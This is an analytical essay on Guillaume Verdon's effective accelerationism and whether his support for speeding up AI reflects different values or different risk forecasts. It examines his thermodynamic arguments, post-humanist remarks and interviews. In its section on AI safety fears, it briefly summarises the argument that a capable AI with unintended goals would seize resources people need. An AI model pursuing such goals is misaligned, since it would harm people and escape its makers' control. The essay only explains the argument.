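# What Guillaume Verdon's e/acc writings and interviews show about his values

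## Guillaume Verdon, e/acc, and how to tell different values from different forecasts

Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist and the founder of Extropic, a company that designs chips for artificial intelligence. Under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, he co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and holds that society should speed up technological growth, including AI. His main opponents are AI safety advocates, who think advanced AI could cause catastrophe and want research, rules or delay to prevent it.

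Commentators disagree about how deep that opposition goes. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argues that anyone who takes human-level AI seriously must read e/acc as a plan to hasten humanity's replacement by machines. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* compares e/acc with effective altruism (EA), the movement to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and finds their visions of the future "more or less identical". So Verdon may want a different future than safety advocates do, or he may want much the same one and judge the risks differently.

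### Verdon's career

Verdon told Lex Fridman that he went into theoretical physics hoping to find a theory of everything (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Lex Fridman Podcast). He worked on black holes and the early universe, then decided the way forward was to augment human abilities with machines. That led him to quantum machine learning, which runs learning algorithms on quantum computers, and to jobs at Google and at X, the research lab of Google's parent company, Alphabet. After about eight years, he came to think he had studied the very small and the very large but missed the scale in between, where living things exist and heat and random fluctuations matter most.

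Extropic, which he co-founded in 2022, is trying to build hardware based on that idea. Its chips use the natural fluctuations of transistors to draw random samples from programmable probability distributions, an operation useful in generative AI. In July Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. Verdon's business benefits when AI grows, so he has a reason to favour faster AI development whatever his values are.

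### The start of e/acc

Verdon opened the Jezos account so he could anonymously try out ideas from physics on societies and economies. Few people knew who ran it until Forbes identified him in December 2023 (Fortune, 2023). He met Bayeslord, his still pseudonymous co-founder, through Twitter's live audio rooms. In March 2023, the two told the investor Marc Andreessen and others that five to twenty people would talk there until three or four in the morning about the meaning of life and their dislike of EA and AI safety (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). A friend called Zesty coined the name "e/acc", a play on "effective altruism" that the group meant as trolling.

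The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the launch tweet to May 2022 and adds that Jezos later admitted it was a bit of a "shitpost". In July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the movement's main theoretical text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which uses thermodynamics to argue for acceleration.

Verdon is harder to read because e/acc's founders kept their early statements short and wanted to raise morale. Bayeslord said they had no time for 50,000-word rebuttals, and that being hard to pin down turned out to shrink the "attack surface area". Short texts leave readers to fill in the reasons. Verdon said he had watched talented friends sink into despair about AI, and he described e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity". He told Fridman that pessimism and optimism are both hyperstitions, beliefs that become more likely to come true because people hold them. This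 view gives him a motive to sound more hopeful than he is, so his public forecasts may not match his private ones.

The other half of the name comes from philosophy. Nick Land, the British philosopher behind much of modern accelerationism, treats capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and may leave the human species behind. In a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord credit Land with viewing capitalism as a form of intelligence. In the March 2023 conversation, Andreessen summarized Land's view as being that science, technology and financial markets have together been building crude AI for about 300 years, and that people are now starting to build the real thing. Another speaker, Amjad, added that this "techno-capital machine" might not run for humanity's benefit.

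The group then disagreed with Land, or at least with his tone. "It's actually good," Andreessen said of capitalism, and Amjad answered that this was what "effective" meant in "effective accelerationism". They didn't say whom it is good for. If capitalism is good because it makes people healthier and richer, it is a means to that end, and Verdon's goals could be quite ordinary. It might instead be good because it makes intelligence grow, whether or not any people are around to share in it.

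Some evidence supports the ordinary reading. Earlier in the same conversation, Andreessen defined his accelerationism by material progress and the gains in human welfare lost to stagnation, and asked whether that was e/acc. Verdon replied, "Nailed it." But friendly agreement with a famous ally is weak evidence, and the *Notes* had already disclaimed any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate", the living tissue that human minds run on.

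Sympathizers differ in similar ways. The investor Joe Lonsdale presents e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to pessimism and says it could bring a renaissance to the West. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* places it closer to the old extropian mailing lists, where people who wanted to transcend human limits discussed nanotechnology, space expansion and copying minds into computers.

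### What AI safety advocates fear and want

The central fear is that a system more capable than people will pursue goals its makers did not intend. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a standard version of the argument, which rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources and their own continued operation. If both are true, a powerful system whose goal is indifferent to people has a reason to take what they need to live.

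By the spring of 2023, about a year after e/acc began, safety advocates were making fairly specific demands. The New Atlantis reports that in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In May 2023 leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, who were building the technology themselves, signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". People can fear AI and still want it, and many safety advocates hope for the same cures and abundance that accelerationists promise.

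Jezos and Bayeslord have also repeatedly backed efforts to align AI with human welfare, according to The New Atlantis, and Bayeslord called such "reliability engineering" valuable work. Truthdig's comparison needs more care because it concerns effective altruists, some of whom would welcome a future populated by digital minds. Verdon could resemble them closely and still want something that a safety advocate who cares mainly about human survival would reject.

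### Values, forecasts and the call to go faster

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person wants because it leads to something else, such as money, for most people. A risk estimate is a judgment of how likely a bad outcome is, and people who want the same things can make different estimates.

Policy advice mixes the three. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Jezos calls giving to charity "a waste" because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does, and he recommends investing in startups. An effective altruist could read this as a claim about means, that a dollar invested helps more people than a dollar given away. Jezos could equally be praising growth for its own sake, and his advice to donors would be the same.

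A call to speed up AI has the same problem. Suppose someone compares two policies by scoring how good each possible outcome would be, multiplying each score by the outcome's probability under that policy, and adding up the results. Anyone who hears only the recommendation learns which policy had the larger total, but many different combinations of scores and probabilities would produce the same ranking.

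Here is an invented forecast with three outcomes.

| Outcome | If society accelerates | If society delays |
|---|---|---|
| People thrive alongside AI | 60% | 70% |
| Conscious machines thrive, no people | 30% | 5% |
| Nothing of value | 10% | 25% |

Nora cares only whether people thrive. She scores the outcomes 100, 0 and 0, so accelerating is worth 60 to her and delaying is worth 70, and she prefers to delay. Felix accepts the same forecast but thinks a world of thriving conscious machines would be almost as good as one with people in it. He scores the outcomes 100, 95 and 0, so accelerating is worth 60 + 28.5 = 88.5 to him and delaying is worth 70 + 4.75 = 74.75, and he prefers to accelerate.

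Nora's forecast could also change while her values stay the same. Say she comes to believe that accelerating gives a 90% chance that people thrive, a 5% chance of machines alone and a 5% chance of nothing, while her view of delay stays as it was. Accelerating is now worth 90 to her and delay 70, so she joins Felix in calling for speed. Both could sign the same manifesto, Felix despite seeing a 30% chance that conscious machines thrive and no people are left, and Nora because she thinks that chance is small.

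Felix's scores are also more extreme than they need to be. With the forecast in the table, the two policies tie when the machine future scores 40, and any higher score favours speed. A person could think that losing humanity would be terrible, rate a machine civilization at less than half the value of a human one, and still want to accelerate.

Asking people for their p(doom), their probability that AI will kill all or most people, doesn't help much either. Suppose AI kills everyone in each of the futures without people. Then Felix and Nora, before she changed her forecast, would both report 40% if society accelerates and 30% if it delays, yet they would still vote differently. A p(doom) combines the futures in which machines flourish without us with those in which nothing flourishes, which are the outcomes Felix most wants to distinguish.

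### Questions to put to each text

Nora and Felix differ in what they would say about outcomes, so the first thing to look for in any of Verdon's texts is what he calls good in itself. Human welfare, consciousness, intelligence, growth and the use of energy are all candidates, and he may praise several without saying which serves the others. Land's influence complicates this. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes an essay in which Land rejects orthogonality and denies that values are separate from intelligence. Land holds that drives Bostrom would call instrumental are advanced intelligence's own values. Anyone who agrees with him may find the distinction between ends and means artificial, but Land has still answered the question of what is good in itself, because he names the growth of intelligence as the thing worth having.

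Knowing what Verdon would want if his forecast proved wrong would help identify his values. Suppose accelerating gave people only a 30% chance of thriving, with a 60% chance that only machines thrive and a 10% chance that nothing does. Nora would go back to favoring delay, which she values at 70 against 30 for accelerating, while Felix would still favor accelerating, which he values at 87 against 74.75 for delay. A plain statement from Verdon that he would slow down if he thought AI likely to replace people would therefore be strong evidence that his values are close to Nora's. His silence would show much less, because someone who believes in hyperstition has a reason not to dwell on bad forecasts in public.

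It also matters whether Verdon would accept a future without humans, and it is easy to confuse predicting such a future with tolerating or wanting it. In a comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, a defender of Verdon objects to critics who infer from his belief that minds can run on silicon that he is content for AI to kill everyone. The objection is fair as far as it goes, but the commenter supports it by citing Verdon's view that a world with less consciousness has less value than a world with more. Felix fully agrees with that view, which rules out a future in which nothing of value exists but not a future of conscious machines.

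### A dispute over power

Verdon might share Nora's values, and even the safety advocates' estimate of what a rogue AI could do, and still disagree with them about means. In the conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed, he called the dispute "a war of top down vs bottoms up" and said that wanting to slow things down and wanting control were the same goal. He relied on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members vary more in fitness. Verdon applies this to companies, cultures and AI models. He argued that regulators make a system easier to control by suppressing variation, which slows its adaptation. He granted that more variation brings "more potential for downside" as well as upside.

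Bayeslord's worry was more political. He traced part of e/acc's origin to a 2019 paper by Bostrom on the fragility of civilization. In Bayeslord's paraphrase, which he admitted was loose, the paper recommends world government and a "global panopticon" with predictive policing. "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," he said. The commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* also thinks the main disagreement is about means, specifically whether markets by themselves push AI towards what people want.

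Much of this is a forecast, though it sounds like a statement of values. If central control of AI tends to end in tyranny or stagnation, that affects the probabilities of the outcomes under delay. But someone can also value freedom from control for its own sake, which changes how they score those outcomes. In Nora's original forecast, 30 of the 70 points under delay might be futures where people live comfortably while a handful of officials or executives run everything. If she scores those futures at 50, delay falls to 40 + 15 = 55, and she prefers accelerating, at 60. Her preference changes even though she still doesn't value machine successors and hasn't revised the odds that people survive.

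That result depends on assuming that acceleration spreads power around. If half of her 60 points under acceleration also belong to futures that a few companies control, accelerating drops to 45 and she favors delay again. Verdon's argument about power therefore works only if there is reason to think speed disperses control. People who share his worry can also favor a different remedy. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative called d/acc, which would speed up defensive and decentralizing technology first. It therefore helps to ask of each text who Verdon expects to control AI under either policy, and whether he objects to what they would do with that control or to anyone having it.

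## The 2022 "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" and their argument from thermodynamics

Verdon and Bayeslord published the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022 as a list of bullet points, which they described as "quickly put together". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon later called the post his "experimentation" with applying thermodynamics to the wider world. A single odd word in it is therefore weak evidence of his values. The order of the argument is better evidence, because it starts with claims about matter and ends with advice.

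### From matter to markets

The argument begins with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, and entropy, a measure of how spread out energy is. Verdon and Bayeslord write that life arose when matter rearranged itself to extract energy from its surroundings and use it to preserve and copy itself. This idea, called dissipative adaptation, comes from the physicist Jeremy England. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

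The "Notes" treat the rest of history as special cases of the thermodynamic argument. On this account, living things replicate because more copies burn free energy faster, and evolution follows from that. Intelligence serves the same purpose over shorter periods, by spotting patterns that help an organism get resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, in a "simple phase transition", as when water freezes. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. Under capitalism these compete, and resources tend to flow to the ones most useful to civilization as a whole, so the "Notes" call capitalism "a form of intelligence".

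Up to this point Verdon and Bayeslord are describing the world. In the next bullet they make a recommendation, writing that one goal of e/acc is to acknowledge this adaptive principle and "help its acceleration". They give no reason to help before that bullet. Further down they write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilizations.

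"Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" uses words that make the step from physics to values easy to miss. It calls having more entities consume free energy "more optimal", which already sounds like praise. It also switches from matter converting free energy into entropy, in the opening bullets, to civilizations converting it into "utility", in the bullet about the will of the universe. These are different outcomes, since a forest fire converts free energy into entropy very effectively but produces almost nothing anyone wants. Even if thermodynamics did favor entropy, the essay would need a further argument to show that it favors utility.

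### What the Crooks relation compares

Verdon and Bayeslord say that dissipative adaptation derives from a theorem they credit to Jarzynski and Crooks. The physicist Gavin Crooks published the relevant relation in 1999:

P_forward(W) / P_reverse(−W) = exp((W − ΔF) / kT)

A laser can pull open a folded molecule in water, and running the same pull backwards lets the molecule refold. When this is repeated many times, thermal jostling makes the work slightly different each time. P_forward(W) is the probability that opening the molecule takes an amount of work W, and P_reverse(−W) is the probability that refolding gives that same amount back. ΔF is the difference in free energy between the open and folded states. T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is roughly the energy of one thermal kick.

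If the work exceeds ΔF by 10 kT, opening the molecule with that much work is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as getting all of it back on the return trip. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* illustrates the same idea with billiards. Friction turns the cue ball's energy into heat in the table, and the entropy this produces determines how unlikely the balls are to roll back to where they started.

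In both examples, the relation compares a process with its reversal. It doesn't compare opening the molecule with doing something else to it, so it can't show whether a future full of computers is more likely than one full of forests. Burning down a library is almost impossible to reverse, but that doesn't make it likely to happen. Verdon told Fridman that paths on which matter gets better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely". The Crooks relation supports this only if he means more likely than the same paths run backwards.

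### What England adds

In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012, published in a journal in 2013), England applied this kind of reasoning to things that copy themselves. He estimated how unlikely it is that a new bacterium will fall apart into the food it came from, and used that to derive the least heat that copying must release. The minimum is higher for faster copying and more durable copies. For an *E. coli* cell that divides every 20 minutes, he found that the actual heat is less than three times the minimum, and he admired that efficiency.

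England's result sets a minimum on the heat a self-replicator must release, and a high minimum can be a handicap. He compared RNA and DNA versions of a simple molecule that copies itself every hour. The RNA version must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so it would have to release at least 16, and it can't copy itself in this case because the reaction doesn't supply that much.

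Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's relation a different way and judged that it rests on "serious physical ideas". He lists as one of its consequences that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. This is fairly close to what Verdon says, although Ruelle doesn't predict that such a replicator will grow faster.

Kolchinsky (2024) disputes even this link in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*. England's formula assumes that each copy multiplies at a fixed rate and decays back into its ingredients at a fixed rate. Kolchinsky shows that both rates can stay fixed at every population size only if making a copy involves infinite dissipation. Real replicators can instead decay into waste products, but no universal law ties the speed of that separate process to the heat released by copying.

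Dissipative adaptation, a later and more ambitious idea of England's, does compare different outcomes. It concerns matter that is continually driven by an outside source, such as light, shaking or a voltage. Occasionally the matter absorbs a burst of energy that carries it over a barrier into a new shape. If that energy then escapes as heat, it can't carry the matter back. As these changes accumulate, the matter comes to look well fitted to whatever is driving it.

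In England's formula, the relative likelihood of two end states depends on the energy of each state, how accessible each one is, and how much work the matter absorbed on the way there. Suppose arrangements A and B have the same energy, but every path to A absorbs and dissipates 10 kT and every path to B only 2 kT. If they are equally accessible, A is about 3,000 (e^8) times as likely as B. If A is 10,000 times less accessible, B is about three times as likely as A, even though it dissipates less.

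England therefore assumed that a huge variety of states are equally accessible, and he called this a "speculative hypothesis" that researchers must test in particular systems. He also warned that matter that absorbed a lot of energy in the past may not keep doing so. Sometimes the most likely result is a heap of broken pieces, so we can't assume that dissipation always increases. The experiments he cited as encouraging were small. In one, 40 conducting beads in oil under a strong voltage tended to settle into branching shapes that dissipated energy faster. In another, silver nanoparticles clumped together under laser light, and their optical response shifted towards the laser's wavelength.

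*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which England co-wrote, predicts this kind of adaptation whether or not anything in the system can copy itself. So even if the hypothesis is right, it favors arrangements that suit a particular energy source, not life in particular, let alone intelligence or corporations. Verdon and Bayeslord bring up consciousness in their sixth bullet, but England avoids the word as too loaded, according to Nautilus' *How Do You Say Life in Physics* (2016).

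### Fisher's theorem and the case for variance

For markets, Verdon and Bayeslord rely on Fisher's theorem rather than Jeremy England's work. Under the theorem, the gain in average fitness is proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose firms making up half of an industry, by size, grow 2% a year and the rest grow 6%. Average growth is 4%, and it rises by about 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster firms take over. If half the industry instead shrinks by 6% a year and the other half grows by 14%, average growth is still 4%, but at first it rises by 1 percentage point a year. Rules that make firms more alike would slow this rise.

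Fitness here means only growth. A company that sells an addictive drug can be fitter than one that treats addiction, and Fisher's theorem applies equally to the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria and the spread of good products. Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that over-regulation slows the "advancement of civilization". That follows only if the things that grow faster are also more worth having, which may often be true in a well-run market, but Fisher didn't prove it.

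Selection also works only if some competitors survive. When one firm fails, its rivals take its customers. Safety advocates fear a failure that takes down everyone at once, leaving no better-adapted civilization to take over. In that situation, more variance raises the chance of a loss that selection can't repair.

Verdon and Bayeslord give other reasons to distrust central control. Regulators see only part of the system and rely on models simple enough for people to understand, and corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads through it. Nora, the imagined voter who cares only whether people thrive, could accept these reasons. But if civilization is too chaotic for a regulator to foresee the effects of a rule, it is hard to see how Verdon and Bayeslord can foresee where uncontrolled growth will end. They speak of "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" instead.

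### Post-humanism and the geocentrism analogy

The clearest evidence about values comes near the end of the *Notes*. After saying that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology, Verdon and Bayeslord write that parts of e/acc are post-humanist and give "Beff", Verdon's pseudonym, as the example. These post-humanists think that consciousness and intelligence must move to non-biological materials to spread to the stars. Because the bullet names Verdon, it is good evidence of his own view, whether or not Bayeslord shared it.

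The move to new materials could just mean that people copy their minds onto chips. One commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* would be "fine existing as an upload" and suspects that some of the hostility to Verdon comes from confusion over the word "posthuman". Nora might well think that people would be thriving in a world of uploads.

Another bullet is harder to read that way. Verdon and Bayeslord write that human intelligence would never have emerged if every ancestral species had been "scared of evolutionary forks from itself". A fork is a new lineage, and the species that humans descend from are extinct, so the comparison can reassure only readers who would accept human extinction too.

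The "Notes" also predict that people will one day look back on human-centred views of intelligence as they now look back on geocentrism, the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. This analogy works only if human-centred values are already known to be errors. Geocentrism was a factual mistake that astronomers could correct with better observations, but someone can care most about human beings without being mistaken about any fact, just as a mother can put her children first without believing anything false about them.

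In the same passage, Verdon and Bayeslord write that staying tied to the human form is counterproductive "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". This is perhaps the closest they come to saying what they want for its own sake. Felix, the imagined voter who values conscious machines almost as much as people, could readily agree, while Nora would agree only if she thought more intelligence would help people.

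### The zombie forecast

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves intelligently but has no experiences. Verdon and Bayeslord write that there is "No need to worry" about creating zombie intelligences, because conscious ones will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage. Much of their moral case depends on this forecast, because if it holds, they never have to choose between growth and consciousness. If it is wrong, a civilization could capture the energy of whole galaxies without anyone in it experiencing anything.

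Felix's choice between accelerating and delaying can depend on how likely he thinks it is that the machines would be conscious. In the invented forecast from earlier, he valued accelerating at 88.5 and delaying at 74.75, assuming that the machines in the future without people were conscious. Suppose he now thinks there is only a 40% chance of that, and scores a future with machines that aren't conscious at 0. Accelerating falls to 60 + 11.4 = 71.4 and delaying to 70 + 1.9 = 71.9, so he narrowly prefers to delay, even though his values haven't changed. He would prefer to accelerate only if he put the probability above about 42%.

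Verdon and Bayeslord support the forecast only with their earlier bullet on consciousness, which they introduce with the word "posited". One commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called the zombie claim a "central crux", and another asked both sides for evidence. A third defended it, arguing that consciousness was evolution's shortest route to human abilities, but doubted that fun or happiness gives much advantage. On that view, the winning minds might be conscious and miserable. Engineers can also take routes that evolution couldn't, such as building aircraft that don't flap their wings.

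Timing is another problem, because zombies can lose an evolutionary contest only while they have conscious rivals. If the first powerful AIs are unconscious and displace everyone else, no conscious rivals will remain. Another commenter thought the first human-level AI was unlikely to be conscious and concluded that anyone who wants to preserve consciousness has a reason not to rush.

The forecast suggests that Verdon cares about consciousness, since otherwise zombies would be nothing to worry about. But he and Bayeslord offer it as one of several replies to "AGI alarmists", so they may only be addressing other people's worries. An earlier list of e/acc tenets, which Know Your Meme reproduces, is stronger evidence about the movement's aims because it names preserving the "light of consciousness" as the overarching goal for humanity.

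### Is, ought and gravity

A reader's comment under the *Notes* puts the main philosophical objection well. Suppose your mother's doctor could treat her cancer, but says it is the will of the universe that she die so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can feed new life. He then spends the visit explaining how nutrients move through ecosystems. All of this explanation may be correct, but it gives no reason to let her die. Mother Jones makes the same charge under its usual name, the naturalistic fallacy, which here means treating what happens in nature as what ought to happen.

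A defender could reply that the doctor has misread the will of the universe and should save the patient, because thermodynamics favors life that captures energy and keeps itself going. But a tumour also captures energy and grows. To prefer the patient, the defender has to judge that her kind of life is worth more, which doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

When Fridman asked whether people should be wary of reducing human experience to an equation, Verdon replied that people can't ignore gravity, whether or not they believe in it, and that thermodynamics is also "there whether we like it or not". He said he and his allies were only trying to point out what is and "chart a path forward" from there.

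This is sensible advice about limits, since any plan for a civilization has to account for its need for energy. But physical laws don't establish what people should do. Engineers who understand gravity build aeroplanes, and a government can delay an AI system for a year without breaking any law of physics. Verdon also said in the same answer that his claim is "just a statistical statement about the future" and that we aren't on "stiff rails". If so, people have some choice about which future they get, and they need values to make that choice.

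His reply seems to be common. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a critic complains that when he raises the naturalistic fallacy, e/acc supporters don't address it and instead argue that anyone who fights the universe will lose. Even if that is true, it shows only that resistance is futile, not that the outcome is good.

Verdon looks to physics for moral principles as well as limits. In 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, he described e/acc as a framework built from physics for "describing what is good, what is moral from first principles". The gravity reply can't support that claim. The growth of intelligence and civilization is better treated as something he values, which leaves the question of how much of the rest of the argument would persuade someone who doesn't value it.

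### Why an inevitable process needs a movement

Verdon's appeals to inevitability make it less clear why anyone should join e/acc. The earlier tenets on Know Your Meme include a line about technology and markets, "This force cannot be stopped". If that is true, neither safety advocates nor accelerationists can make much difference.

Verdon's answer is hyperstition, the idea that believing in something can help make it come true. He told Fridman that around the start of 2022 he saw a destructive "doom mindset" about technology spreading online. He said that, according to the laws of physics, the future will be better "statistically", "and we can make it so." He said he felt a responsibility to engineer a movement of viral optimism.

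This is consistent if the good future is only probable, because it then makes sense to try to make it more likely. But if beliefs can shift the odds enough to justify a movement, regulation and safety research might shift them too, and physics no longer determines which future arrives. Optimism also isn't necessarily the safer belief. A driver who worries about ice slows down and is less likely to crash. Verdon gave Fridman no estimate of how strongly beliefs affect the future, and no reason to think that fear of AI causes more accidents than it prevents.

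Verdon could argue more modestly that growth is inevitable somewhere in the long run, while the fate of any particular civilization is open. He came close to this on Manifold, where he said that people can't stop progress but can avoid causing unnecessary suffering on the way, and that those who refuse to accelerate will die out. This version gives a movement something to do. It also means that Verdon cares which civilization carries growth forward and how much its members suffer, and neither concern follows from a law that growth anywhere would satisfy.

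## Verdon's statements after Forbes named him and his interview with Lex Fridman

On 1 December 2023 Forbes revealed that Verdon was Beff Jezos. *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) describes how reporters matched details that Jezos had revealed about himself with public facts about Verdon. Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics, then compared recordings of Jezos with talks Verdon had given. He found that the speaker was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else.

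Verdon confirmed the identification and gave Forbes an interview. He said e/acc's goal was to increase "the scope and scale of civilization", which he measured by how much energy it produces and consumes. Pirate Wires, which attacked Forbes for naming him, says he gave this interview "under extreme emotional duress". Verdon later said that the reporters had contacted his investors and "had me cornered". The pressure may have affected his exact words to Forbes, but he repeated the energy goal to Lex Fridman four weeks later, when he had had time to think.

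In between, he told his side of the story to the podcaster Erik Torenberg and several guests on Moment of Zen. The conversation apparently ran again as Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). Nouns News' *Who Is Beff Jezos?* summarizes it but looks machine-made. It calls Verdon "her" and e/acc "eak", so only its direct quotations can be trusted much. In one of them, he warns that a few companies with a government-backed monopoly could decide what AI models are allowed to output. According to the summary, he also predicts that people will direct "fleets of AI", much as executives run companies. If that is accurate, he expected humans to stay in charge.

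### How much the persona's posts count

In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés reports that Verdon told Forbes he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that Jezos's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified". Verdon gave a fuller account on the Lex Fridman Podcast on 29 December. He said Jezos began as a character who expressed Verdon's own thoughts, made "a bit more extreme" (02:41:01). He also said the movement used "meta-irony", which leaves people unsure whether it is serious (01:55:46), and that jokes let it "sneak in deep truths" (01:58:25). By then he considered the two identities "fully merged", and he said they had begun to merge before Forbes named him.

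If Beff Jezos was an exaggeration of Verdon, the posts probably show the direction of Verdon's views but overstate their strength. Baker-White reports that Jezos said people who fear AI doom "are instrumental to forces of evil and civilizational decline". Under his own name, Verdon told Fridman that effective altruists were trying to do good, and that he would probably support AI safety work if nobody were doing it (02:11:44). The contempt looks like part of the act, but the energy goal looks like his own view, because he stated it as himself in both interviews.

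Even under his own name, Verdon may have argued for more speed than he wanted. He told Fridman that the best balance is "always somewhere in the middle" and that e/acc pushes for speed and disruption because the other side had become too strong (01:51:05). His arguments for speed therefore don't show where he thinks the right balance lies.

Verdon also had a company to promote, Extropic, which had just announced a $14.1 million funding round. Fridman was a gentle interviewer. CJR's *The Idiot* (2025) calls his podcast style "anti-journalistic". He raised most of the main objections to e/acc but often didn't press Verdon when he answered indirectly.

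### Energy instead of pleasure

Verdon came closest to describing a difference in values when Fridman asked him about effective altruism. He said e/acc and effective altruism are both "trying to do good to some extent" (02:28:55) but have "different loss functions" (02:29:54). In machine learning, a loss function is the number a model is trained to minimize, so he meant that the two movements have different aims. He said effective altruists count pleasure and suffering, while e/acc measures progress by energy.

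He had two complaints about counting pleasure (02:29:04). It can lead people to work on the pain of farmed shrimp, which he thought "not that productive". It can also lead to wireheading, in which people stimulate their brains, or scroll TikTok forever, and feel good while they decay and die. The shrimp remark separates him from anyone who thinks animal pain matters a great deal. The wireheading complaint is less revealing, because an effective altruist who adds up pleasure over centuries would also reject wireheading, since a life that ends early in decay contains less pleasure.

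Neither complaint has much to do with AI safety. Nora cares only whether people thrive, but she needn't think thriving is only pleasure, and she can fear extinction without caring about shrimp.

Elsewhere Verdon said that the process of adaptation that produced life and civilization "is good and we should keep it going", and called this "the core thesis" (01:49:43). He also said "I am for death", because people and companies that lived forever would leave no room for new ones (02:45:57). Nora could accept some of this, since a king who never died would be a problem for everyone else. But Verdon also wanted people to live longer. He argued that a complicated world takes longer to learn about, and didn't mention that people might enjoy the extra years.

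In another passage he put consciousness first and treated growth as a means of preserving it. He said that part of e/acc is to appreciate "the preciousness of consciousness in our universe", and that people who cherish it have a responsibility to "scale it in order to preserve it" (00:49:37). He added that this appreciation is "not just centered on humanity", which suits Felix, who also values conscious machines, better than it suits Nora.

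### Whether anyone can game an energy score

Verdon said that energy is an "objective measure" that "cannot be gamed" (02:29:54). His yardstick is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much power they use. He described its milestones to Fridman as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the whole output of the sun, and the equivalent for a galaxy (01:45:43). A formula usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan fills in the values between them:

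K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2×10^13 watts, and the logarithm of that is 13.3, so humanity scores about 0.73. A score of 1 takes 10^16 watts, or 500 times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, humanity would reach that level in a little over 300 years.

Energy use is hard to fake, which is an advantage over asking people how happy they are. But a country can use more energy without benefiting anyone. Its score would rise if it replaced its 10-watt LED bulbs with 60-watt filament bulbs that give the same light. An engineer who designs a chip that does the same work with a tenth of the power lowers the score, unless somebody uses the power saved. Verdon designs chips himself and presumably wouldn't consider such a chip a step backwards.

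Two civilizations could each use 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the sun's output, with one full of happy people and the other made up of machinery that runs and repairs itself but experiences nothing. Both would score (26 − 6) / 10 = 2. If energy use is all Verdon values for its own sake, he has no reason to prefer the first. He can prefer it if he treats energy use as a sign of something else, but then he needs to say what that is.

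Verdon's wording mostly suggests that energy is a measure rather than a goal. He told Forbes that it measures the scale of civilization, and he told Fridman that it measures progress and that both movements want to "ensure humanity flourishes". But the phrase "loss function" suggests that energy is a goal, because a loss function is something engineers try to optimize.

He may never have felt a need to choose. The *Notes* predict that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones, and if so, the mindless civilization would lose. Fridman came close to the problem when he asked about the tyranny of an equation, but he moved on after Verdon's reply about gravity. Most likely, Verdon uses energy to track the growth of a conscious civilization, which might or might not include humans.

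### The four goals and who wrote them

Fridman also read out four goals from a blog post called "What the F* is e/acc": to harness more energy, to increase human flourishing through policies that favor population and economic growth, to create artificial general intelligence, and to develop transport to other planets and stars. Human flourishing is listed as a goal in its own right, so if Verdon wrote the list, it would be good evidence for the ordinary reading of his values.

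It isn't clear that Verdon wrote the post. Fridman introduced it with "you write", and Verdon didn't correct him. But the episode notes for Lex Fridman Podcast's *Guillaume Verdon* (2023) link to an e/acc blog separate from the newsletter that published the *Notes*, and Verdon wasn't the only person writing for the movement.

When Fridman asked him to build on the list, Verdon gave a different goal. He wanted the "human techno-capital memetic machine" to become self-aware and engineer its own growth (01:48:20). He said the machine consists of humans, technology, capital and memes. He didn't say that it exists for the benefit of humans, though they come first in its name.

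### Values he shares with his opponents

A safety advocate could have made several of Verdon's other remarks. He argued for AI "out of responsibility to the future humans we could carry" (00:56:42), meaning that a larger civilization could support more people and we owe it to them to build one. He also repeated the geocentrism analogy from the *Notes*, but gave a more human-centered reason. He told Fridman that exploring kinds of intelligence unlike our own could bring "a massive benefit to our wellbeing" (00:47:06).

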